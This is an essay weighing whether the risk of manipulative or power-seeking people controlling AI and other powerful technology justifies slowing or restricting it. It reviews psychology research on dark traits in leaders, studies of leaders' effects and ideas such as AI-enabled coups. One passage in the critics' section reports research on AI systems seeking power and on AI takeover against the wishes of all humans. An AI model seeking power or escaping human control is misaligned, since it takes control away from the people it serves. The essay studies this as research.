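# Whether the danger of power-seeking people controlling powerful technology justifies caution about advancing it

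## The argument and its parts

Some arguments for caution about advancing powerful technology concern accidents or machines that escape human control. Another concerns the people in charge. Some of those who gain control of states, armies and large companies want power over others and manipulate people to get it. Powerful technology multiplies the harm they can do, so societies should advance it cautiously. Writers have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and nanotechnology, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the main case.

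Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few organisations that build them. Alignment means getting an AI system to do reliably what its operators intend. Alignment alone does not remove the danger from power-seeking people, because an aligned system would also do what a tyrant intends if the tyrant operated it. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it.

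### Five premises and a conclusion

A controller is a person who can direct a powerful technology, such as a head of state, a military commander or the chief executive of an AI company. An outside attacker is a person or small group without high office who uses a technology to cause mass harm. Power-seeking, in a person, means wanting control over others for its own sake or well beyond what the person's role requires. With these terms the argument has five premises:

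1. Power-seeking and manipulative people reach control often enough to matter.
2. A controller's character affects how much harm follows.
3. Powerful technology multiplies that harm, whether rulers or outside attackers hold it.
4. The usual checks (courts, elections, rival powers, subordinates who refuse orders) will not be ready in time.
5. Caution lowers expected harm by more than it costs, and by more than other remedies would.

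The conclusion is that societies should advance powerful technology cautiously.

A rough formula shows how the first four premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a strongly power-seeking and manipulative person holds control. Let *d* be the extra harm such a person does with today's tools, compared with an ordinary controller. Let *m* be the factor by which new technology multiplies that harm, and *u* the share of it that checks fail to prevent. Then the expected harm is roughly

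*H* = *p* × *d* × *m* × *u*

If any factor is close to zero, so is *H*. The formula is a simplification, since one technology can raise two factors at once. Machines that replace soldiers, for example, multiply a ruler's reach (*m*) and also remove the soldiers who might have refused an order (*u*). The formula fits outside attackers only loosely. They do not need to hold office, so for them *p* is the chance that somebody has both the will and the means to attack, and the relevant checks are police work and vaccines more than courts.

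The claim about checks is the least familiar of the four. Dean Ball traces political power to labour in *These Parchment Barriers*, a post for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team that gives only his own views. Rulers have always needed enough soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could end that dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. Both arguments extrapolate from how institutions have worked so far. No one has observed a state that can do without its people, so the size of the effect is a guess.

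### The dark traits

Psychologists describe manipulative and callous characters with four personality traits, the dark traits. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, set them out:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's importance and an excessive need for admiration.
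- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Each trait is a matter of degree. Plenty of people flatter their boss, but very few would kill a friend to secure a position. The argument concerns people with extreme levels of these traits, and any line between them and everyone else is partly arbitrary.

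Power-seeking is distinct from dark traits such as narcissism and Machiavellianism, though people with those traits often crave power. A sincere reformer who trusts nobody else with the job may crave it too, and a test for dark traits would not flag that person.

### Four forms of caution

"Caution" covers four policies with different costs and different effects.

| Form of caution | Everyday example | Counterpart in AI |
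|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | A driver reduces speed in fog | Developers pause, or train stronger models less often |
| Making each step conditional on safeguards | A learner drives alone only after passing the test | A company releases a stronger model only after outside auditors approve its security |
| Restricting access | A pharmacist keeps strong painkillers behind the counter | A developer keeps a model's weights private and vets its users |
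| Building defences first | A family fences the pool before filling it | Companies repair weak software before AI systems that can exploit it spread |

Whichever form the argument takes, its first four premises can all be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that power-seeking people will cause 100 units of expected harm if nothing changes. Slowing development reduces that harm to 85 units but adds 20 units by delaying medicines and growth. Society is then 5 units worse off, even though the danger was real.

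Now suppose the losses from delay are only 5 units, so that slowing has a net gain of 10. A programme that keeps manipulative people out of high office reduces the harm from 100 to 70 and also loses 5 units, for a net gain of 25. Slowing is now worthwhile, but screening is the better first choice. If a society can do both, slowing is worth adding if it still produces a net gain once screening is running. If slowing still removes 15 per cent of the remaining harm, it prevents 10.5 of the 70 units, for a net gain of 5.5.

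Caution can also increase the harm. If careful developers stop and ruthless ones continue, the technology ends up with the people who prompted the caution.

In a short profile, *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies. It accepts the concern about character, though it says the problem's size relative to others is unclear. It proposes better tests of people rather than slower technology.

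In the formula, screening lowers *p* and stronger institutions lower *u*. Slowing the technology delays the rise in *m* without permanently lowering any term, so it helps mainly if somebody uses the time to lower *u*. Slowing only postpones the harm if the checks would never be ready, and it gives up benefits for no gain if they would be ready anyway. The case for slowing therefore depends on the people who build the checks needing more time and using it well.

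Restricting access to a powerful technology keeps it from outside attackers but leaves it with the people who control it, so a policy meant to prevent attacks may make abuse by those people more likely.

### From lone attackers to rulers and company heads

Bill Joy (2000) made the best-known early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* that warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy, a computer engineer, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he insisted that he was no enemy of technology.

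Joy mainly compared the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. The new technologies would require only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would empower "extreme individuals". His example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

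Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the precedent of the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, and the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical arms. He also considered building defences first. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself.

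Joy compared remedies, as the fifth premise requires, but only briefly. He asserted that shields could not arrive in time. He granted that the technologies had "untold promise" but said little to justify giving it up, beyond suggesting that people's material needs have a limit. He was more candid about the difficulty of enforcement, since companies rather than government laboratories were developing these technologies and inspectors would have to check them on an unprecedented scale.

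Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that the technologies were coming whatever anyone decided, and he recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He disputed Joy's remedy but left his account of the danger largely unchallenged.

A fear of rulers already appeared in Joy's essay, in a passage by Kaczynski that Joy had found in a book by Kurzweil. Kaczynski imagined a future in which humans keep control of intelligent machines. A "tiny elite" would then control the large systems, no longer need anyone else's work, and be able to do as it liked with the rest of humanity. Joy saw some merit in this, but his own remedies dealt with attackers and accidents. The lone attacker remained the main concern for most of the next two decades, and in 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized that fear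 in his "vulnerable world hypothesis".

Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay shifted attention to dictators and chief executives. In May 2023, leaders of the AI industry signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued in response that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do great damage long before any rogue AI could. Judging from history, it argued, the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gather power and wealth, and the signatories were the people best placed to do so.

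By 2025, the research group Forethought had published a report on how a few people could use AI to stage a coup, and Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, had described how advanced AI could concentrate power far beyond present levels. She starts from a world that is unequal but still divided, in which no country earns more than a quarter of global output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

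Company heads have since voiced this fear. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* reported that a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate concerns. These correspond closely to the dangers from outside attackers and from controllers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted the passage in which Amodei ranks AI companies next after authoritarian governments as a source of risk, because they have the data centres and expertise and can influence enormous numbers of users.

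Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told his staff in the autumn that it would be terrible for a single company to build an AI strong enough to eliminate its competitors. That account comes from Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a Romanian article that relays a report from the American site Moneywise. He found two alternatives acceptable, an independent global authority over the industry and a joint international laboratory.

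*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and that alignment succeeds. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only company leaders come to a lower figure, about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too strong and stop it. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that is itself based on gut estimates, so they are better evidence of where someone who has studied the question closely sees danger than of how large the danger is.

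### "Overstated" and "misdirected"

Critics object that the concern is overstated or that it is misdirected, and each objection needs its own reply. Those who call it overstated deny or weaken one of the first four premises. They argue that manipulative people seldom reach the top, that their character makes little difference, that technology multiplies the harm less than people fear, or that the checks will hold. Those who call it misdirected accept the danger, at least for the sake of discussion, but deny that caution is the best response. Evidence of dictators' crimes has no bearing on whether a pause would work, and dictators could still be dangerous even if no one could enforce a pause.

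The two charges interact. In the invented example, slowing removed 15 per cent of the harm at a loss of 5 units. Slowing is well worth that loss when the harm is 100 units, but not quite worth it when the harm is 30, because it then removes only 4.5. A critic who shows that the danger is a third of its supposed size may therefore defeat the case for caution without discussing policy.

A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objects that the danger is overstated. The commenter argues that large companies and governments will build very capable AI first, so by the time small groups can build it, there will be many other capable systems with a stake in stopping them. This is a serious objection to the fear that outside attackers will try to take over the world. It doesn't address the danger from the people who control the technology, because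 they run the large organisations that would build it first.

Two long-standing sceptics of environmental catastrophism make both charges in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They agree that governments and criminals can misuse AI, but argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that workable remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than alarmed writers suppose. The first point concerns the size of the danger, and the second concerns the choice of policy.

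Worstall makes one version of the "misdirected" charge in *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, a blog post for the free-market Adam Smith Institute. He shares the fear of power-seekers but finds them in government. He argues that people who want money are eventually satisfied but people who want to rule never are, so private owners should hold whatever power AI creates. This argument works only if people who seek money do not also seek power, and Amodei's warning about his own industry is a reason to doubt that.

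Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines gradually replace them, without any coordinated grab for power. Keeping manipulative people out of office would not stop that process.

Others think the main danger lies in the AI systems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review what they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, in which the power-seekers are machines that pursue their own goals. The feared outcome is usually called AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of all humans. People who hold this view often favour the same policies as those who worry about power-seeking humans. Paul Christiano, who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the risk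 of takeover means developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Support for slowing AI is therefore weak evidence that people accept the argument about power-seeking humans, since many supporters would want to slow down even if everyone who controlled AI had good intentions.

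## Whether power-seeking and manipulative people reach the top

The argument's first premise is that power-seeking and manipulative people gain control often enough to matter. This could be true because such people seek high positions more than others do, because the people who choose leaders prefer them, or because power makes its holders worse. None of these effects has to be strong, because some controllers would be manipulative even if manipulative people reached the top only as often as everyone else.

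Some power-seeking and manipulative people have certainly reached the top. Althaus and Baumann name Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot as dictators with clearly elevated dark traits. But these examples don't show how often such people reach the top, and the list may be skewed. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians and journalists probably see more signs of a dark personality in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. To estimate a rate, researchers have to measure character without knowing what the person went on to do. Nearly all the studies that come close to this are of students, managers and office workers, so any conclusion about presidents or the heads of giant companies is an extrapolation.

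### Measuring traits that people hide

Most measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews. A candidate for a powerful job knows to say no when asked whether he enjoys manipulating people. *What is malevolence?*, a long review of research on these traits, calls self-report surveys "pretty useless" for picking out the worst people when a job is at stake, because those who game the survey are probably more worrying than those who answer honestly.

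Dishonesty is less of a problem in anonymous surveys, since people gain little by lying. People also have at least partial insight into their own dark traits, and some admit to them. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. But agreeing with such a statement is easy, and few of these people would act on it.

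The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, developed by the psychologist Robert Hare, depends less on what people admit. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. Researchers commonly treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. Some items concern manipulation, grandiosity and lack of guilt, and others impulsiveness, poor self-control and a lack of realistic goals.

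Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the manipulative items but low on the impulsive ones are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both. Such people can plan, wait and keep up appearances. They seldom commit the crimes that lead to prison and have no reason to see a therapist. Much of the research on psychopathy studied prisoners, so it mainly describes people who were caught.

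Questionnaires written for the general public have a different weakness. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014) explain in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* that the main personality factor in the Checklist mostly reflects callousness, while the corresponding factor in a widely used questionnaire, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, mostly reflects boldness, meaning social confidence, fearlessness and calm under stress. A brave and kind person could score high on boldness. A finding that psychopathic traits go with leadership may therefore show little more than that confident people become leaders.

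Researchers miss some manipulative people at the top because those people hide their manipulation, but they also wrongly include others by counting boldness as a dark trait, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Who goes after power

Lilienfeld and colleagues gave a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory to readers of *Scientific American Mind* who had just been offered an article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths". Among the 3,388 people who gave usable responses, those with higher scores had more often held leadership and management posts. The researchers call the association moderate, and boldness accounted for most of it.

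The sample was hardly representative, because respondents volunteered after reading an article that presented some psychopathic traits as admirable. The survey counted even heading a group project as management, and 63 per cent of respondents qualified. Respondents also reported their own careers, and some clearly did not answer seriously. The researchers excluded two who claimed to have held 1,337 and 6,000 leadership positions. Even if everyone else told the truth, the survey cannot distinguish people who sought a post from those pushed into one.

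Economists have measured ambition more directly, by asking students which careers they want and then giving them a chance to cheat. In a dice task, each student rolls a die repeatedly in private and reports the results, earning more money for higher numbers. A student who reports far more sixes than chance would produce almost certainly lied, though no single report can prove it. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) used such a task with students in India and found that those who cheated were more likely to prefer government jobs. Students who behaved generously were less likely to want them.

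The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds* reports that cheaters were 6.3 per cent more likely to want such jobs, a modest difference. Cheating was common, with more than a third of students claiming dice totals that honest reporting would produce only 1 per cent of the time.

Hanna and Wang's study is more useful than its effect size suggests. They also gave the dice task to serving civil servants, and those who cheated were more likely to behave corruptly at work. Questions about attitudes to corruption did not reliably predict which students wanted government jobs, which fits the worry that people hide such attitudes when asked. They add that selecting applicants for ability would not have made the recruits any less prone to corruption on average.

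Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, and found the opposite. Honest students were more drawn to public service, while dishonest students cared more about money and leaned towards better-paid private jobs.

The two results are compatible if dishonest people seek jobs where dishonesty is profitable. A government post offers bribes in a corrupt system but only a moderate salary in Denmark. On this reading, the share of dishonest applicants depends on what the position offers and how closely others watch it. A post with enormous power and little oversight would attract people who want power without oversight. A country with clean government may still have such people, because they may be seeking senior jobs in business instead.

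This is an inference from two countries that differ in many other ways, including pay, culture and the prestige of the civil service. The students were also choosing among ordinary careers. Someone who adds a few points to a dice score for a small sum is very different from someone who would seize a state. Neither study measured the desire for power over others.

### Who gets chosen

People who want a position still need somebody to grant it. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) studied 203 managers and professionals whose employers had picked them for management training. Babiak had unusual access to them as a consultant to their seven companies in the United States, and he scored them on the Psychopathy Checklist.

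Eight of the 203 managers, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more, while four-fifths scored between 0 and 3. The researchers then converted the scores to a shorter version of the test to compare the managers with the general public. On that version, 3 per cent of the managers reached the equivalent cut-off, compared with 0.2 per cent of a community sample, although the managers' average score was slightly lower.

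The companies' own records show how colleagues saw the high scorers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, psychopathy scores correlated at 0.33 with ratings for communication and 0.30 with ratings for strategic thinking, but at −0.71 with being a team player and −0.41 with the boss's appraisal of the person's work. The scores had no relation to rank (0.02), even though people with such poor appraisals ought to rank lower. Babiak and colleagues suspect that charm made up for bad work, because executives who judge potential by instinct can mistake grandiosity for confidence and coldness for toughness.

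The study is famous, but its evidence is weak. Its headline figure comes from eight people, so even if the sample had been random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. The sample was not random, because the companies chose who took part. Babiak did all the scoring, with no second rater to check him, and the comparison with the public depends on a rough conversion between two tests. In *Leaders without ethics in global business*, Boddy, Ladyshewsky and Galvin (2010) surveyed 346 white-collar workers and reported that "corporate psychopaths" are more common at senior levels, a link with rank that Babiak and colleagues did not find.

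*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 92 samples, found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation between those tendencies and being an effective leader was weak and negative. The paper concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations "may be overblown". Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

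The pooled figure combines different results for men and women. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. Women with these tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, but tended to be rated less effective. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Landay and Harms write that organisations do a poor job of screening out potentially destructive people and fail to screen out such men at all, which is less comforting than "overblown" implies.

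*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014), another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern for narcissists, who are more likely to become leaders but no better at leading. Their advantage in becoming leaders disappears once researchers account for extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, Wang and Pinto, 2023) pooled 55 samples with 9,029 people and found that those who adjust their behaviour more to suit an audience, a habit called self-monitoring, are also more likely to become leaders. Many decent people and many manipulators are outgoing and good at adjusting to an audience, so selectors who reward these traits will have trouble telling the two groups apart.

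The best evidence against the idea that nasty people have an advantage in reaching the top comes from *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020). Most research in this field measures personality and position at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Anderson and colleagues used personality tests that students had taken at American universities before starting their careers, and traced the students about 14 years later. They registered their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gave.

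In the first study, of 457 people, disagreeable students did not end up with more power. A student who was one standard deviation more disagreeable than average later scored 0.045 standard deviations higher on a scale combining influence, control over subordinates and rank. The uncertainty range was −0.04 to 0.14, so the true effect could be zero. The figure for extraversion was 0.25. A second study, of 214 people, added ratings from 540 co-workers and found almost the same effects, 0.02 for disagreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion.

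The second study also offers an explanation. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable people, and disagreeable people had no clear advantage even in organisations with a combative culture.

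This is stronger evidence than a magazine survey or a consultant's scores, but it has limits. Disagreeableness is a broad trait of normal personality that covers rude and cold people as well as cunning ones, and cunning people can suppress the rudeness that held the others back. About a third of the people contacted for the first study replied. Participants were around 38 years old on average, and the first study left out people in organisations with fewer than five employees, which would exclude founders at the earliest stage. Few if any participants can have controlled a powerful technology.

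Anderson and colleagues write that "nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals". Disagreeable people were no scarcer at the top than in the general population, so they were not being filtered out. A selection process that ignores character is enough to support the argument about dangerous technology, even if it doesn't favor disagreeable people.

Small correlations can produce larger differences at the extreme end. Suppose that dark traits and power both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.1, which is conventionally considered weak. A person whose dark traits are two standard deviations above the mean would be about 1.6 times as likely as the average person to be in the top 1 per cent for power, and about twice as likely to be in the top one in 10,000. This assumes that the same pattern holds at every level of power, and the small curved relationships that Landay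 and colleagues found are a reason to doubt it. In the SPSP article, Landay and Harms suggest that some boldness helps a leader but that too much recklessness and nastiness does not.

The studies don't cover the top one in 10,000. According to *What is malevolence?*, psychological experts tend to rate US presidents as more narcissistic than the general public, but they base those ratings on biographies and public behaviour because presidents aren't assessed with the Checklist. A survey of American managers also wouldn't show whether autocracies are different. Where rivals rise by betraying and eliminating each other, the contest could favour ruthless people so strongly that their share of the general population hardly matters.

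### What power does to people

Even a perfect selection process would not help much if power made decent people worse after they were chosen. David Kipnis tested this in 1972 by having students manage workers in a simulated business. Some managers could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and dismiss them, while others had only their title. Those with the added powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' efforts and were less interested in meeting them socially.

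Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had leaders divide a payment between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose to enrich themselves in a way that left the group with less in total. In a first experiment with 478 people, leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice behaved more selfishly. A second experiment, with 240 people, tracked decisions over time. People who scored high on honesty started out less selfish, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

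Both experiments assigned power at random or by design, which is a strength because the powerful participants were not simply the ones who had wanted it. But participants held power only briefly, over strangers and for small stakes, with no courts or newspapers to fear. Attempts to replicate laboratory effects of this kind have had mixed results, and it is unclear how much we can learn about a head of government in his fifteenth year in office from a student who underpays four imaginary workers.

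Anderson and colleagues favour the same explanation for nasty bosses: the job may have made them disagreeable, but they didn't get it by being disagreeable. Their own data don't fit this well. When they measured personality again at the end of the 14 years, they still found no link between disagreeableness and power. If holding power had made people notably more selfish, the powerful participants should by then have been more disagreeable than the rest. Power may still change how people behave without changing how they describe themselves, since someone who now gets his way without arguing might sincerely consider himself agreeable. Or the effect may be small for a department head and larger for people with more power.

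If power does corrupt, the evidence on selection is harder to interpret. Babiak, Boddy and Lilienfeld all measured personality in people who already held their positions, so some of the dark traits they recorded could be a result of success. Screening leaders on entry would also be less effective, because someone who passed the test could develop these traits over ten years in office.

Manipulative people could also become overrepresented among leaders by staying in office longer. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeable people are better at holding on to power once they have it. If 4 per cent of new leaders were strongly manipulative and lasted twice as long as the others, they would fill nearly 8 per cent of positions at any given time, even though selectors had not favoured them.

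### How many controllers it takes

For a single controller, *p* in the formula for expected harm is simply the share of controllers who have strongly elevated dark traits. With several controllers, the chance that at least one of them does is higher. If there are *n* controllers and each is an independent draw, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that any one controller lacks the traits. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* controllers lack them, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one has them.

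Choosing *p* is the hard part, because it depends on the test and threshold used. *What is malevolence?* summarises a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues of 16 samples, with 11,497 people in Western countries. The meta-analysis found psychopathy in 4.5 per cent of adults when it counted every kind of test, and in 1.2 per cent when it counted only the Psychopathy Checklist. Among managers, executives and certain other professional groups, the figure was 12.9 per cent. The rate of narcissistic personality disorder also depends on the threshold. In one large American survey, it was 6.2 per cent if only one symptom had to cause distress or impairment, and 1.0 per cent if every symptom had to.

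The values of *p* in this table therefore only illustrate how the formula works, and nobody has measured the true value for heads of government or of technology companies.

| Share with strongly elevated dark traits (*p*) | 5 controllers | 10 controllers | 30 controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| 12.9% | 50% | 75% | 98% |

With ten controllers, the chance that at least one is strongly manipulative is about 10 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and about 34 per cent if *p* is 4 per cent. Successors count too, so ten positions that each change hands twice over a generation have 30 controllers. At 4 per cent, it is then more likely than not that at least one of them is strongly manipulative. The dispute over whether psychopaths are slightly more common among executives therefore matters less than it first appears. To refute the premise on these grounds,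 a critic would have to show that such people are much rarer at the top than elsewhere, and none of these studies shows that.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the controllers' characters are independent of each other. But controllers in one industry or political system come up through similar contests, and the same kind of investor or party official often chooses them, so they are likely to resemble each other. Resemblance makes it less likely that any of them is manipulative, but more likely that many are if one is. If all ten were alike and *p* were 4 per cent, the chance of at least one manipulative controller would fall from 34 per cent to 4, but in that 4 per cent of cases all ten would be manipulative and none would restrain the others. The average number of manipulative controllers is 0.4 either way.

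The "at least one" figure also applies only if each controller can do great harm alone, as with a weapon that any of ten governments could fire. If the ten are rivals and the danger is one of them prevailing, the winner's character matters. With *p* at 4 per cent and an even contest, the chance of a manipulative winner is 4 per cent, the same as with a single controller. If manipulative competitors are each three times as likely to win as each of the others, because they will do things the others won't, the chance rises to between 9 and 10 per cent.

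## How much a leader's character decides the harm

The second premise is that a controller's character affects how much harm follows. It fails if wars and purges result from economic crises or ideologies and would have happened under almost anyone. The extra harm from a manipulative controller, *d* in the formula, would then be close to zero, and how often such people gain power would hardly matter.

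### From traits to catastrophe

Althaus and Baumann base their argument on the conduct of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Under Mao, officials tortured and killed millions of people, often on his instructions, and he enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler watched the film repeatedly. All three also spent enormous resources on personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of narcissism.

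Personal cruelty doesn't by itself explain millions of deaths, so Althaus and Baumann describe several routes from trait to catastrophe:

- Risk-taking: people with dark traits, psychopathy above all, take more extreme risks. Such a leader might act recklessly in a nuclear crisis, or ignore warning signs while running an AI project.
- Threats: people with these traits rely more on threats at work, and a ruler who threatens readily makes conflicts more likely to escalate.
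- Refusal to compromise: such rulers probably care less about reaching a peaceful bargain.
- Permanent rule: a dictator with advanced AI might never lose power, and nobody would be left to restrain him.

Most of the psychological evidence behind this list comes from ordinary people, and bullying in an office is very different from handling a nuclear crisis. Althaus and Baumann do cite one finding about national leaders, that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But people who rate past presidents usually know which of them went to war, and this could bias their ratings. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence "fairly weak" for several links, including those from malevolent leaders to war, reckless decisions and global dictatorship, and they describe their specific scenarios as speculative.

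### Leaders who died in office

A leader's character can matter only if leaders affect what happens to their countries. Comparing a country before and after an ordinary change of leader can't show whether they do, because the economy often causes the change. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are less common when growth is high.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Such deaths come at more or less random times, whatever the economy is doing. They left out assassinations, which unrest may provoke. For each of the 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and after.

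A death can replace a bad leader with a good one or the reverse, so Jones and Olken looked for unusually large changes in either direction. Growth also varies by chance. Let *σ* be the normal year-to-year variation in growth, *T* the number of years in each average, and *θ* the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If each leader's quality is unrelated to that of the predecessor, the variance of the changes around leaders' deaths, divided by the variance that chance alone would produce, is

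*J* = 1 + *T* × *θ*² / *σ*²

If leaders make no difference, *J* is 1. Jones and Olken found 1.31. With *T* at 5 years and *σ* at 6 percentage points, *θ* is about 1.5 points of growth a year, which would make an economy roughly 15 per cent larger over a decade. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time on one of their tests and 2 per cent on the other, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming.

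The effect came from autocracies. *J* was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which implies about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders, the value expected by chance. Jones and Olken attribute this to constraints on the leader's power. A prime minister can carry out only what parliament and party will accept, and a successor faces the same limits, whereas an autocrat can turn personal wishes into policy. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, who forced farmers into collectives and launched the Cultural Revolution, and by 5.9 per cent a year after him.

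Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine cases where the country had no political parties, but could detect none in the 15 where parties existed. They also found no effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because those states were too weak to carry out their leaders' plans. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because a ruler needs both freedom from checks and an organisation that can carry out orders to do great good or harm.

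Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, found much the same among 339 European monarchs who ruled between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. These monarchs inherited the throne, and generations of marriage between relatives left some heirs less able than others, in ways nobody at the time understood. A monarch one standard deviation more able than average expanded the state's territory by 16 per cent. Where parliaments or other bodies limited the monarch's authority, ability made almost no difference. The paper also cites research by Clark, Murphy and Singer, who found that chief executives matter less in companies with a well-defined governance structure.

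### What growth figures leave out

Leaders can affect outcomes without their dark traits being the cause. "Quality" in Jones and Olken's study means a leader's effect on growth, which could come from ability, economic beliefs or good advisers. *Leader Value Added* points out that their method also can't identify what any particular leader contributed. The study of monarchs measures intelligence much more than morals, and it counts a clever, ruthless king who conquered his neighbours as a success.

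Economic growth is a poor guide to atrocities, because an economy can grow while the government murders a minority. Jones and Olken also looked at armed conflict and found no unusual change after leaders died, though they warn that wars are so rare that their test could have missed an effect. Their scale also put every conflict with more than 1,000 deaths a year in the top category, so a border war and a world war could get the same score.

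The average effect of replacing one leader with another reveals little about the few episodes of mass violence that account for most of the deaths. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by Althaus and co-authors, counts 116 episodes since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of the deaths.

Kim (2018), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, found that between 1955 and 2004, leaders who had come to power through revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. Kim argues that these leaders tolerate more risk and see violence as appropriate and effective, which resembles Althaus and Baumann's account. But his explanation also includes their commitment to transforming society and the loyal, disciplined organisations they built while fighting. His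 result supports the claim that it matters who rules, but it doesn't show that dark traits are the reason.

### Ideology, instability and hindsight

Ideology may explain more of the harm than personality does. In the 2026 essay, Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They consider it a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are the First World War and the killings in the Congo under King Leopold, where the main motive was greed. By their count, fanatical actors caused 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence and clearly non-fanatical ones 16 per cent. They classified the cases themselves and are unsure about many.

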